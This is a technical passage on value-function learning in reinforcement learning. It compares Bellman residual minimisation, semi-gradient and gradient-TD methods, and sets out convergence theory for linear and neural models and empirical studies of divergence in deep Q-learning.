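With unbiased samples, the residual-gradient method gets the A-split example right, but it fails again on a small variation that Sutton and Barto call the A-presplit example. The variation replaces A with a state A₁ that always leads to B and a state A₂ that always leads to C. Episodes start in A₁ or A₂ with equal probability, and both states have the same features, so the model must give them the same value.

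Every transition is now deterministic, so the squared TD error equals the squared Bellman error, and the minimum is still at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. A second sample from A₁ would lead to B again and change nothing. B and C have their own weights, so their values could be exactly right, but the method distorts them to reduce an error that comes from the features A₁ and A₂ share.

To a learner that sees only features and rewards, the two examples look identical, yet the weights that minimise the Bellman error differ. Sutton and Barto conclude that the Bellman error is not "learnable", meaning that no amount of such data determines it. They give a second pair of environments to make the point without episodes:

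- In the first, A leads to B with reward 0. From B, the process returns to A with reward 1 half the time and stays in B with reward −1 otherwise.
- In the second, A leads with reward 0 to B or to B′, with equal probability. B always returns to A with reward 1. B′ always gives −1 and leads to B or B′ with equal probability. B and B′ have the same features.

Both environments produce the same stream of data. The learner sees an A, then a run of apparent Bs, each with a reward of −1 except the last, which has a reward of 1. A run of length k has probability 2⁻ᵏ in both. With all estimates at zero, the first environment has no Bellman error. In the second, the error is 1 at B and −1 at B′, and the mean squared Bellman error is 2/3. With γ = 0.9, the minimiser in the second environment is about −0.33 for A and 0.17 for B, even though A has its own weight and zero is an accurate estimate for it.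 The minimiser lowers A because doing so reduces the error on the step from B into A.

Semi-gradient TD gives zero in both environments, since A and b are averages of observed features and rewards. The value error also differs between environments that produce the same data, but the same weights minimise it in each. The squared gap between an estimate and the observed return equals, on average, the squared value error plus a variance that does not depend on the weights, so fitting to returns finds these weights.

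This objection applies only when the features omit information about the state. A learner that can tell all states apart can, in principle, estimate the Bellman error at each one.

### Descending the projected error instead

The projected part of the Bellman error is a more accessible target, because it depends only on observable averages. Let g(w) = b − Aw be the expected semi-gradient update without the step size, and C = ΦᵀDΦ as before. For a linear model,

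‖ΠT_πV_w − V_w‖_d² = g(w)ᵀ C⁻¹ g(w),

and half of this falls most steeply in the direction

AᵀC⁻¹(b − Aw).

Sampling this direction raises the old difficulty, because both A and g(w) contain the next state. Gradient-TD methods, which Sutton and others introduced in 2008 and 2009, solve it with a second set of weights h that estimates C⁻¹g(w). This is the solution of an ordinary regression of the TD error on the features, so the learner can update h after each step:

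h ← h + β [ δ − x(s)ᵀh ] x(s).

The number x(s)ᵀh is then a prediction of the Bellman error at s, averaged over many earlier transitions instead of depending on the latest next state. Two rules for w use it:

- GTD2: w ← w + α [ x(s) − γx(s′) ] x(s)ᵀh
- TDC: w ← w + α [ δ x(s) − γx(s′) x(s)ᵀh ]

GTD2 is the full-gradient update with the predicted error in place of the sampled one. TDC, short for TD with gradient correction, is the semi-gradient update plus a correction term. With off-policy actions, the importance ratio ρ multiplies all of these updates. The convergence proofs require h to adapt much faster than w, so that it stays close to its target. Both methods need a second step size and roughly twice the computation, which still grows only linearly with the number of weights.

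Once h has converged for the current w, the expected change in w is −α AᵀC⁻¹A(w − w∗). The matrix AᵀC⁻¹A is positive definite whenever A is invertible, whatever the sampling distribution. This removes the instability of off-policy TD, but w∗ is still the solution of Aw = b.

On the chain at γ = 0.9, gradient-TD converges to w = −2.5, the point that semi-gradient TD moves away from. The value error there is 6.8 times the smallest achievable. At γ = 0.8, semi-gradient TD and GTD2 both converge to 5, but GTD2 takes 25 times as long with the same α, because A²/C is 0.004 while A is 0.1. At γ = 5/6, where A is zero, the projected error is the same for every w, so GTD2 stays where it starts.

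On Baird's counterexample, TDC converges slowly even though the fixed points are correct. Sutton and Barto ran TDC with α = 0.005 and β = 0.05. The projected error fell close to zero, but after 1,000 iterations the value error was still almost 2. The weights were still moving towards correct values, but very slowly, because the remaining projected error was so small.

### The maximum over actions

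For control, T replaces T_π in either loss. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, analyse the Bellman loss for linear models, with equal weight on every state–action pair. Within each cone of weights that share a greedy policy, the loss is quadratic. It is continuous across the boundaries between cones, but its gradient can jump there, and the loss as a whole need not be convex. They call a boundary point stationary if some weighted average of the gradients from the adjoining cones is zero.

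In a table, this condition reads

(I − γP_β)ᵀ(TQ − Q) = 0,

where P_β holds the transition probabilities under some mixture of greedy policies. The matrix I − γP_β is always invertible because γ is below 1, so the Bellman error must be zero at every pair. Every stationary point is therefore Q∗, even though the loss is not convex. A descent method that takes the shortest vector among the averaged gradients and adjusts its step size by trial converges to it, though more slowly than value iteration.

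With fewer weights than state-action pairs, the features multiply the equation on the left, and the argument fails. A stationary point still always exists, because the loss lies above a convex quadratic that grows in every direction and so must have a minimum. The projected Bellman optimality equation, by contrast, may have no solution. There may be several stationary points, and their Bellman errors need not be zero. Lee and Yang relate these points to the slanted projections that Scherrer used for policy evaluation.

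In the one-state problem with rewards 1 and 0, features 1 and 2 and γ = 0.5, Q-learning settles on the worst policy at w = 0.5. The mean squared Bellman error is

½(1 + w²) for positive w and ½[ (1 − 0.5w)² + (1.5w)² ] for negative w.

Both expressions fall as w approaches zero, so the only minimum is at w = 0, where the two actions tie and the loss does not favour the better one. In practice, training tends to end up favouring the worse action. If w starts positive, it shrinks towards zero without changing sign, so the action with no reward looks better throughout. If w starts negative, the slope does not vanish as w approaches zero, so a step will usually overshoot and make w positive.

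Greedy-GQ, which Maei and others introduced in 2010, extends the gradient-TD approach to Q-learning by descending the projected error with the maximum in the target. On the three versions of the one-state problem from the section on control, the methods compare as follows, with equal sampling:

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | γ | Q-learning | Full gradient | Greedy-GQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 (worst policy) | 0 (tie) | 0.5 (worst policy) |
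| 1 and 0 | 0.9 | Diverges | 0 (tie) | 0 (tie) |
| −1 and 0 | 0.9 | −0.43 (worst) from any start below 2.5 | −0.08 (worst) or 1.18 (optimal) | −0.43 (worst) or 2.5 (optimal) |

In the second row, the projected equation has no solution. Greedy-GQ still converges, but to a point where the projected error is not zero. The third row is the best case for true gradients. The optimal solution at 2.5 repels Q-learning but attracts Greedy-GQ from any positive start, and the full gradient also has a stable optimal solution. From a negative start, Greedy-GQ and the full gradient both end with the worst policy. The full gradient's two minima have very different losses, 0.03 and 0.50, so running it several times and comparing the losses would find the better policy here.

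Lee and Yang also bound the error at the global minimum. The largest error in Q is at most

(1 + γ)√n / (1 − γ)

times the unweighted distance from Q∗ to the closest representable function, where n is the number of state–action pairs. If the model can represent Q∗ exactly, the global minimum is therefore correct, though descent may stop at another stationary point. In the first row of the table, the bound is 5.7 and the actual largest error is 2. The true values of the two actions differ by only 1, so a bound of this size cannot say which of them the policy will take.

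Lee and Yang also study a smooth version of the loss, which replaces the maximum with λ log Σ exp(Q/λ). This loss is differentiable everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent works on it. In the tabular case, gradient descent converges exponentially fast to the solution of the smoothed Bellman equation rather than to Q∗. Both analyses use the exact operator, so applying either method to sampled data still requires dealing with double sampling.

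### Whether a small Bellman error means good values

The argument for minimising the Bellman error is that it bounds the value error. For policy evaluation under any sampling distribution that covers all states, Scherrer shows that the value error is at most √C/(1 − γ) times the root mean squared Bellman error. C is the largest ratio of a transition probability to the sampling share of the state it leads to, so it is large when transitions concentrate on rarely sampled states. On the chain with equal sampling, C is 2. No such bound exists for the projected error, which can be zero while the values are arbitrarily bad.

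Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, argue that the guarantees are too loose to be of much use. If e(s, a) is the error of the estimate at a pair, the Bellman error there is

γ E[ e(s′, a′) ] − e(s, a).

Value errors of the same sign largely cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, estimates that are all too high by 1 have Bellman errors of size 0.01. If each estimate is instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the Bellman errors have an average size of about 1, the same as when every estimate is too high by 100. On the policy's own discounted distribution, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

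Their second objection concerns missing data. An example is the chain with γ = 0.5, a table of values, and data containing only the transition from state 1 to state 2. Both entries start at 0, which is correct for state 2. The semi-gradient raises the entry for state 1 to its true value of 1. The full gradient also lowers the entry for state 2, since that reduces the same error, and stops at 0.8 for state 1 and −0.4 for state 2. The Bellman error on the data is zero in both cases, but the full gradient has made the correct entry for state 2 wrong.

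Fujimoto and colleagues tested both objections on five simulated robot-control tasks. The target policy was a trained expert, and the behaviour policy added increasing amounts of noise to the expert's actions. They compared Bellman residual minimisation (the full-gradient method) with fitted Q-evaluation, which regresses on targets from a frozen copy of the network. The simulator and the policy were deterministic, so double sampling was not needed, and the networks were large enough to reach low Bellman errors. The value errors below are fractions of the average true value.

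| Task and noise level | Residual method: squared Bellman error | Residual method: value error | Fitted method: squared Bellman error | Fitted method: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, none | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, none | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

The fitted method had lower value error than the residual method on every off-policy dataset, although its Bellman error was usually hundreds or thousands of times larger. In both of these tasks, the residual method had lower Bellman error with the noisiest data than with the expert's own data, but its value error was much higher.

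On the expert's own data, the two methods gave similar results, and Fujimoto and colleagues accept the Bellman error as a usable objective there. Among value functions from the same algorithm, a lower on-policy Bellman error went with a lower value error, but Bellman error was not a reliable way to compare different algorithms. They also found that the fitted method's regression loss tracked value error no better than the Bellman error did, so the method's advantage comes from its sequence of updates, not from a better measure of accuracy. Each update can help if the network generalises well enough for the targets to be more accurate than the current estimates. The full gradient interferes with this by moving the targets towards those estimates.

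Scherrer's simulations on random chains seem to support the opposite conclusion, since the residual method did better there on average because TD occasionally made enormous errors. But the two studies test different weaknesses. Scherrer used linear models, often with few features, and solved both problems exactly with every state in the data. The danger in that setting is a nearly singular A. Fujimoto and colleagues used flexible networks and incomplete data, where many functions have almost no Bellman error and the outcome depends on which of them training finds. Large off-policy problems are more like the second setting, which favours semi-gradient updates, though without any guarantee.

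Scherrer also computed tight error bounds for both methods on each problem to see whether the bounds could predict which method would do better. They helped little unless the number of features was close to the number of states. His comparison used exact solutions, which have no sampling noise. He expects such noise to affect the residual method more, so TD may have an advantage when solutions are estimated from samples.

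A hidden error that adds the same constant to every state's value is harmless for control because it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2025 result by Nguyen, who subtracts the Bellman error at one reference state from the errors at all the others and minimises the squared differences. Constant shifts therefore don't affect the loss. In the economic choice models Nguyen studied, this loss produced more accurate policies than the ordinary Bellman loss.

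### Bellman residuals for language models

Text generation avoids two of the obstacles above. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is that text plus the token. The transition is deterministic, so a single sample gives the exact Bellman error, and the model's input contains the whole state.

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) bases a training method for reasoning on this observation. The ordinary residual loss would need a reward for every token, but a maths problem usually has only one reward, for the final answer. The method instead adds up the residuals along a complete response and squares the sum, which requires only the total reward. Residuals of opposite sign can cancel within a response, so the loss can be small even when the Bellman error at individual tokens is large. The paper proves that this weaker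 constraint is enough to optimise the policy, and that training still assigns credit for the reward to the tokens that deserve it.

*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) applies the method to arithmetic, with one sampled response per prompt and no separate value network. A single sample is enough for text because appending a token has only one possible result. The paper credits the trajectory-level sum with avoiding double sampling, but the sum alone would not do so. In the A-split example, the TD errors of an episode add up to 0.5 or −0.5 even when all three values are correct, so the squared total is not zero at the right answer. When a language model queries a search engine or converses with a user, the text that comes back can vary, so a single sample is not enough for those steps.

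## Neural networks: theory and measurements

Most of the guarantees so far concern linear models, whose features stay fixed while the weights change. For a neural network the stopping condition is still Σ_s d(s) B_w(s) ∇V_w(s) = 0, but the gradient ∇V_w(s) depends on w, so the K equations are no longer linear and can have many solutions. Learning is no longer guaranteed to reach any of them, even when the data come from the policy itself.

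### Extra fixed points from curvature

Suppose a single state leads back to itself with reward 1 and γ = 0.5, so its true value is 2. The model has one weight and estimates the value as V_w = w³ − 3w − 1. The expected update is

α (1 − 0.5V_w)(3w² − 3),

which is zero at w ≈ 2.10, where the estimate is correct, and also at w = 1 and w = −1, where the derivative of V_w is zero. The fixed point at −1 is stable. Any run that starts below 1 ends there, with an estimate of 1 and a Bellman error of 0.5, although the data are on-policy and the model can represent the true value. Gradient descent on an ordinary regression problem can get stuck in the same way, so bootstrapping is not to blame here.

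Networks have a cruder version of this fault. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is negative for every state in the data, the weights leading into the unit have zero gradient and stop changing. Updates can then change the network's outputs in fewer directions, so the Bellman errors at a fixed point have fewer equations to satisfy.

Near a fixed point, the expected update changes with w at the rate

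−A_w + Σ_s d(s) B_w(s) ∇²V_w(s).

Here A_w is the matrix A from the linear theory with gradients in place of features, and ∇²V_w(s) is the matrix of second derivatives of the estimate. On the policy's own data, A_w is never destabilising, for the same reason as before. The second term combines the model's curvature with the remaining Bellman error and can have either sign. It is zero for linear models and wherever the Bellman error is zero. The true values are therefore stable on-policy if the model can represent them and its weights have linearly independent effects there. This guarantee does not cover fixed points where some Bellman error remains.

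### A spiral on which on-policy learning diverges

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear model for which no fixed point exists. Their process has three states in a ring. At each step it stays in its current state or moves to the next one with equal probability, so in the long run it spends a third of its time in each. All rewards and true values are zero.

The model has one weight. As w changes, the three estimates follow the differential equation

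dV/dw = (Q + εI)V,

where ε is a small positive number and Q has rows (1, ½, 3/2), (3/2, 1, ½) and (½, 3/2, 1). The estimates at w = 0 add up to zero, and then they do so for every w, which confines them to a plane. In that plane, Q turns a vector by 90 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.866. The possible estimates therefore form a spiral around the origin that slowly widens as w increases. With ε = 0.05, one full turn takes 7.26 units of w and makes the estimates 44 per cent longer.

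The policy's transitions also rotate vectors in this plane. Averaging over next states halves the length of V and turns it by 60 degrees, in the same direction as Q. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman target is 0.45 times as long as V, so it is much closer to the true values.

Suppose V has length 10. The step from V to its target then has a part of 7.75 pointing inward and a part of 3.90 pointing sideways. A table would follow both parts and converge. The spiral model can only move along its curve, and a unit increase in w moves the estimates sideways at a rate of 8.66 and outward at a rate of 0.5. The expected update is therefore α times

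⅓ (3.90 · 8.66 − 7.75 · 0.5) ≈ 10.

The sideways part has the larger effect. Increasing w brings the estimates closer to the current target, but it also moves them further from zero and rotates the next target further. The update has the same sign for every w and is proportional to the squared length of V, so w rises faster as V grows. This happens whenever ε is below 3γ/(8 − 2γ), which is 0.435 at γ = 0.9. With ε = 0, the spiral becomes a circle, and the estimates keep moving around it indefinitely.

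Two groups have run the example. In *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021), with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, TD(0) diverges, while the gradient-TD methods GTD2 and TDC converge. Gu, Ghiassian and Sutton (2019), in *Should All Temporal Difference Learning Use Emphasis?*, used ε = 0.05 and started at w = −10. TD(0) spiralled outward, but emphatic TD drove w down, so that the estimates approached zero. (They reach it only as w goes to minus infinity.)

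The reweighting in emphatic TD cannot explain this result, although Gu and colleagues take it as encouraging evidence for using the method with nonlinear models. On-policy, the emphasis follows F ← 1 + γF whichever states the agent visits, and settles at 10 when γ = 0.9. Emphatic TD(0) is then ordinary TD(0) with a step size ten times as large, and its expected update also points upward. The difference may come from the size of the steps. One large noisy step downward would leave the estimates near zero, where all later updates are tiny.

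### Conditions on the network and the process

The spiral is infinitely differentiable, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called it contrived and left open whether a neural network could fail in the same way. Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019) partly answer this question in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, for the expected on-policy update with very small steps.

Their first result covers homogeneous models, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies every estimate by cʰ for some fixed h. A ReLU network without bias terms is an example, with h equal to its number of layers. For such a model, ∇V_w(s) · w = hV_w(s), which means that the network can always shrink its estimates by shrinking its weights. The spiral lacks this property, since its direction of movement is almost perpendicular to V. Taking the product of w with the expected update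 gives

½ d‖w‖²/dt = h [ V_wᵀDr − V_wᵀD(I − γP)V_w ] ≤ h ‖V_w‖_d [ ‖r‖_d − (1 − γ)‖V_w‖_d ].

The weights therefore shrink whenever the length of the estimates exceeds ‖r‖_d/(1 − γ). Brandfonbrener and Bruna conclude that this length must keep returning to values within the bound, or arbitrarily close to it. They don't prove that it stays there or that the estimates converge.

The bound also guarantees little about accuracy, since a network that always outputs zero satisfies it. Adding a linear part to the network gives a stronger result. The value error then keeps returning to at most 2/(1 − γ) times the error of the best linear fit, a factor of 200 at γ = 0.99. Brandfonbrener and Bruna describe this guarantee as comparable to the one for linear TD, but they use the older linear bound, with a factor of 100, rather than the sharper one, with a factor of 7.1.

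Their second result trades a property of the process against a property of the model. If the process is reversible, meaning that it moves from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s, the matrix D(I − γP) is symmetric. TD learning then descends

½ (V_w − v_π)ᵀ D(I − γP)(V_w − v_π)

for any differentiable model, as Yann Ollivier showed in 2018. It can still stop at a local minimum, but it cannot spiral.

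For other processes, split D(I − γP) into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part R, which is responsible for the rotation. The reversibility coefficient is the smallest value of

( ‖Su‖² + ‖D(I − γP)u‖² ) / ‖Ru‖²

over all nonzero vectors u. The relevant property of the model is its tangent kernel, a matrix whose entry for two states is ∇V_w(s) · ∇V_w(s′). It measures how far an update at one state changes the estimate at the other. Brandfonbrener and Bruna prove that learning converges to the true values from any start if the kernel's condition number, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, always stays below the reversibility coefficient.

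For the three-state ring at γ = 0.9, the coefficient is 8.9. A table has a condition number of 1, so it easily meets the theorem's condition. The spiral has a single weight, so its kernel has only one nonzero eigenvalue and an infinite condition number. Any model with fewer weights than states fails the condition for the same reason, so the theorem applies only to models larger than a table.

Longer returns relax the requirement, because each further step before bootstrapping weakens the rotation. For the ring, a simpler sufficient condition in the same paper allows condition numbers up to about 9 with three-step targets and about 490 with five-step targets. Three-step targets also prevent divergence in the spiral, which the theorem does not cover. They rotate V by 180 degrees, which puts the target directly across the origin with no sideways component, so w falls. With two-step targets,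 w still rises. Brandfonbrener and Bruna also found convergence in simulations with three-step targets, and when they added enough backward moves to the ring.

A general guarantee that TD converges needs some condition linking the model to the process, because for any process in which D(I − γP) has a complex eigenvalue, one can construct a model on which TD diverges. This model can have up to n − 1 directions of movement, where n is the number of states.

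### Wide networks that hardly move

Another way to get a guarantee is to make the network nearly linear. If the weights stay close to their initial values w₀, then

V_w(s) ≈ V_{w₀}(s) + ∇V_{w₀}(s) · (w − w₀).

While a network's parameters stay close to their initial values, its initial gradients act as fixed features and the linear theory applies. A sufficiently wide network with suitable scaling can stay in this region because many small changes to its units add up to a large change in its output.

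Cai, Yang, Lee and Wang used this idea in 2019 for networks with one hidden layer, training only the weights into that layer. Brandfonbrener and Bruna summarise the result as global convergence of TD in the limit of large width, provided the stationary distribution is regular enough. Agazzi and Lu proved convergence in a similar regime the same year. In this regime, the network finds the TD solution for the features fixed by its random initial weights and doesn't learn new ones.

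### Learned features, noise and a moving target

Settai and colleagues prove convergence for wide networks whose features do change. Their network averages the outputs of M hidden units,

V(s) = (1/M) Σᵢ φ(s; θᵢ),

where θᵢ holds all the weights of unit i. As M goes to infinity, one can describe the network by the distribution q of unit weights. This is the mean-field description. Its advantage is that V is linear in q, so fitting q to frozen targets is a convex problem, even though fitting the individual weights is not.

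Before this work, Agazzi and Lu had shown in 2022 that if mean-field TD converges, its limit gives the true values under suitable assumptions. They did not prove that it converges. Settai and colleagues obtain convergence by changing the update in two ways. A penalty of strength η pulls all weights towards zero, and random noise of strength τ shakes them. With the target distribution frozen at q̄, the resulting update minimises

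F(q̄, q) = ½ E[ (r + γV_q̄(s′) − V_q(s))² ] + (η/2) E_q‖θ‖² − τH(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out the unit weights are. Let T(q̄) be the unique minimiser. In actual learning q̄ is q itself, so the network chases T(q) while its own movement shifts T(q).

The proof tracks the gap G = F(q, q) − F(q, T(q)), which measures how far the network is from the best fit to its current targets. Two effects change it:

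- With frozen targets, the gap would shrink at a rate of at least 2ρτ. The constant ρ comes from a log-Sobolev inequality, which describes how quickly a noisy process settles into its equilibrium.
- The movement of the targets can widen the gap again. This effect is at most L_p/(ρτ) times as strong as the first, where L_p measures how sensitive the regression problem is to a change in the target distribution.

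Together they give

dG/dt ≤ −2(ρτ − L_p)G.

If ρτ exceeds L_p, the gap vanishes exponentially and T is a contraction with factor L_p/(ρτ). T therefore has exactly one fixed point, and the network converges to it. A vanishing gap alone would not guarantee convergence, because the network could follow a minimiser that never stops moving. The ratio L_p/(ρτ) plays the same role here as the spectral radius of the fitted map did for linear models with a target network.

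Noise and the penalty also move the fixed point. On the policy's own data, if some distribution q_π of unit weights represents v_π exactly, the value error at the limit is at most

√( τ D_KL(q_π ‖ g) / (1 − γ) ).

Here g is the normal distribution with variance τ/η that the noise and penalty would produce without data. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q_π is from g. If the network cannot represent v_π, the bound has an additional term equal to (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the approximation error.

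Reducing the noise does not remove this bias. For a fixed penalty η, τD_KL tends to η/2 times the average squared size of the unit weights in q_π as τ goes to zero. The penalty would also have to shrink, but the proof may require a large one. Settai and colleagues give one explicit way to verify their condition, in which ρτ equals η minus a constant that depends on the network but not on τ. In their experiments, η is 0.1 and a unit's output can reach 100. By their formulas, η would have to be at least 29,900. The condition is only sufficient, and they say the experiments do not test it.

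The same argument covers an off-policy version of Q-learning that uses a smooth maximum over actions. Its error bound contains the factor 1/((1 − γ)√d_min), where d_min is the smallest share of the data that any state–action pair receives. With a million equally sampled pairs and γ = 0.99, that factor is 100,000. All these results apply to infinitely wide networks trained in continuous time on exact expected updates.

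### How often deep Q-learning produces impossible values

None of this theory covers the networks that practitioners use, so how often they diverge has to be measured. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They tested every combination of four kinds of target, three return lengths, four network sizes and seven ways of choosing stored transitions. They ran each of the 336 combinations three times on every game, for a total of more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames each.

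The true values were unknown, but they had a limit. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in size. Van Hasselt and colleagues counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate passed that limit. The four kinds of target differ in which network picks the next action and which one supplies its value:

| Target | Picks the action | Supplies the value | Soft divergence |
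|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Current network | Current network | 61% of runs |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Delayed copy | Current network | 33% of runs |
| Target Q-learning | Delayed copy | Delayed copy | Among the two lowest |
| Double Q-learning | Current network | Delayed copy | Among the two lowest |

Using one network both to choose actions and to evaluate them favours actions whose values are too high by chance. Separating the two steps without delaying the values nearly halved the rate of soft divergence, and delaying the values reduced it further. Longer returns also made soft divergence rarer, while sampling high-error transitions more often made it more common. These rates are averages over all other settings, including some extreme ones, so they are not failure rates for a well-tuned agent.

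No run diverged without limit. Estimates often grew quickly to more than a million and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduce this pattern by adding one weight, u, to the two-state chain with zero rewards. The estimates become w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and learning adjusts both weights.

With equal sampling, γ = 0.9 and small steps, the expected updates are proportional to

w (0.4 + 0.3u − 0.2u²) for w and w² (0.6 − 0.2u) for u.

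From w = 1 and u = 0, both weights rise at first. Once u passes 2.35, the bracket for w turns negative and w falls to zero, the correct value. On the way, the estimate for state 2 climbs from 2 to about 10.8. At γ = 0.99 it would reach about 2,300. w recovers because u makes the two features more alike, so raising the estimate for state 1 no longer raises its target as much.

The extra flexibility does not explain this on its own. A linear model with estimates w + b and 2w + b can represent any pair of values, but at γ = 0.9 its matrix A has eigenvalues with negative real parts, and learning diverges. Both models represent practically the same functions, but they combine the weights differently, and in the product form learning can change the features.

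### How updates spread between states

The tangent kernel gives a way to ask when such side effects are dangerous. To first order, one expected update changes the estimate at pair i by

α Σⱼ K_ij d_j B_j,

where K_ij is the kernel entry for pairs i and j, d_j is the sampling share of j and B_j its Bellman error. In a table, only K_ii is nonzero. If the kernel stayed fixed, small steps would shrink the largest error whenever

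(1 + γ) Σ_{j≠i} |K_ij| d_j < (1 − γ) K_ii d_i for every i.

At γ = 0.99, the condition requires the combined influence of all other pairs to be less than about half a per cent of a pair's influence on itself. A network that generalises between similar images will hardly ever satisfy this, so the condition is far too strict to predict which runs fail. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel used this kernel to study divergence in deep Q-learning in 2019. Their algorithm estimates a matrix that rescales the updates to correct for generalisation.

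One might expect more flexible networks to behave more like tables. Fu, Kumar, Soh and Levine found some support for this in 2019, when they tried to separate function-approximation error from other causes of failure. Brandfonbrener and Bruna report that divergence was rare in those experiments, and that more expressive networks lowered both the approximation error and the chance of divergence. Van Hasselt and colleagues also expected larger networks to diverge less, but theirs passed the limit of 100 more often. The two findings may be compatible, because a run that overshoots and then recovers still counts as soft divergence. Together, though, they show that a bigger network is not always more stable.

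The MinAtar experiments by Settai and colleagues in 2026 also suggest that results differ between tasks. They evaluated fixed, pretrained policies on simplified versions of the games Asterix and Breakout, using a network with 4,096 hidden units and 200,000 updates on 16,384 stored transitions. On Asterix, the squared TD error on separate data fell and then rose, and a penalty on the weights suppressed the rise. On Breakout, plain semi-gradient learning was already stable and the penalty helped less. Adding noise to the penalty made only a modest difference in either game.

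### Stable values and correct values

Neither the squared TD error on Asterix nor a count of estimates above 100 measures value error. The TD error can be misleading, since in Fujimoto and colleagues' robot-control tests the method with the lower Bellman error often had the less accurate value estimates. The count detects only gross failures. It would miss the one-state problem on which Q-learning settles on the worst policy, because the estimates there stop changing at 0.5 and 1, well within the possible range of 2.

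For a fixed policy, simulation can measure the value error directly, though it takes some computation. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* does this for two small control tasks by running the policy 1,000 times from each of 625 states, and it includes a third task whose values can be computed exactly. With networks of 256 hidden units and data from the policy itself, plain TD(0) had a higher value error on all three tasks than a method that combines slowly updated target weights with a penalty for moving away from the initial weights. Using only the slowly updated target weights or only the penalty also did worse than combining them.

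Gu and colleagues measured the value error throughout learning for a linear model on Mountain Car, with true values from simulations at 500 states. Over 30 runs of 50,000 episodes, the error of TD(0) fell, then rose and settled above its lowest point. They could not explain the rise. One possible cause is that the TD fixed point does not minimize the value error, so a run can pass near better weights on its way there. The rise faded as λ approached 1, where the fixed point does minimize the error.

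Learned values are harder to check in control, because simulating a policy gives the values of that policy, not Q∗. Computing Q∗ requires solving the task, which is possible for small problems but not for most Atari games. A high score shows that the greedy policy is good but not that the values are correct, and a low score may come from poor exploration as easily as from a poor fixed point.
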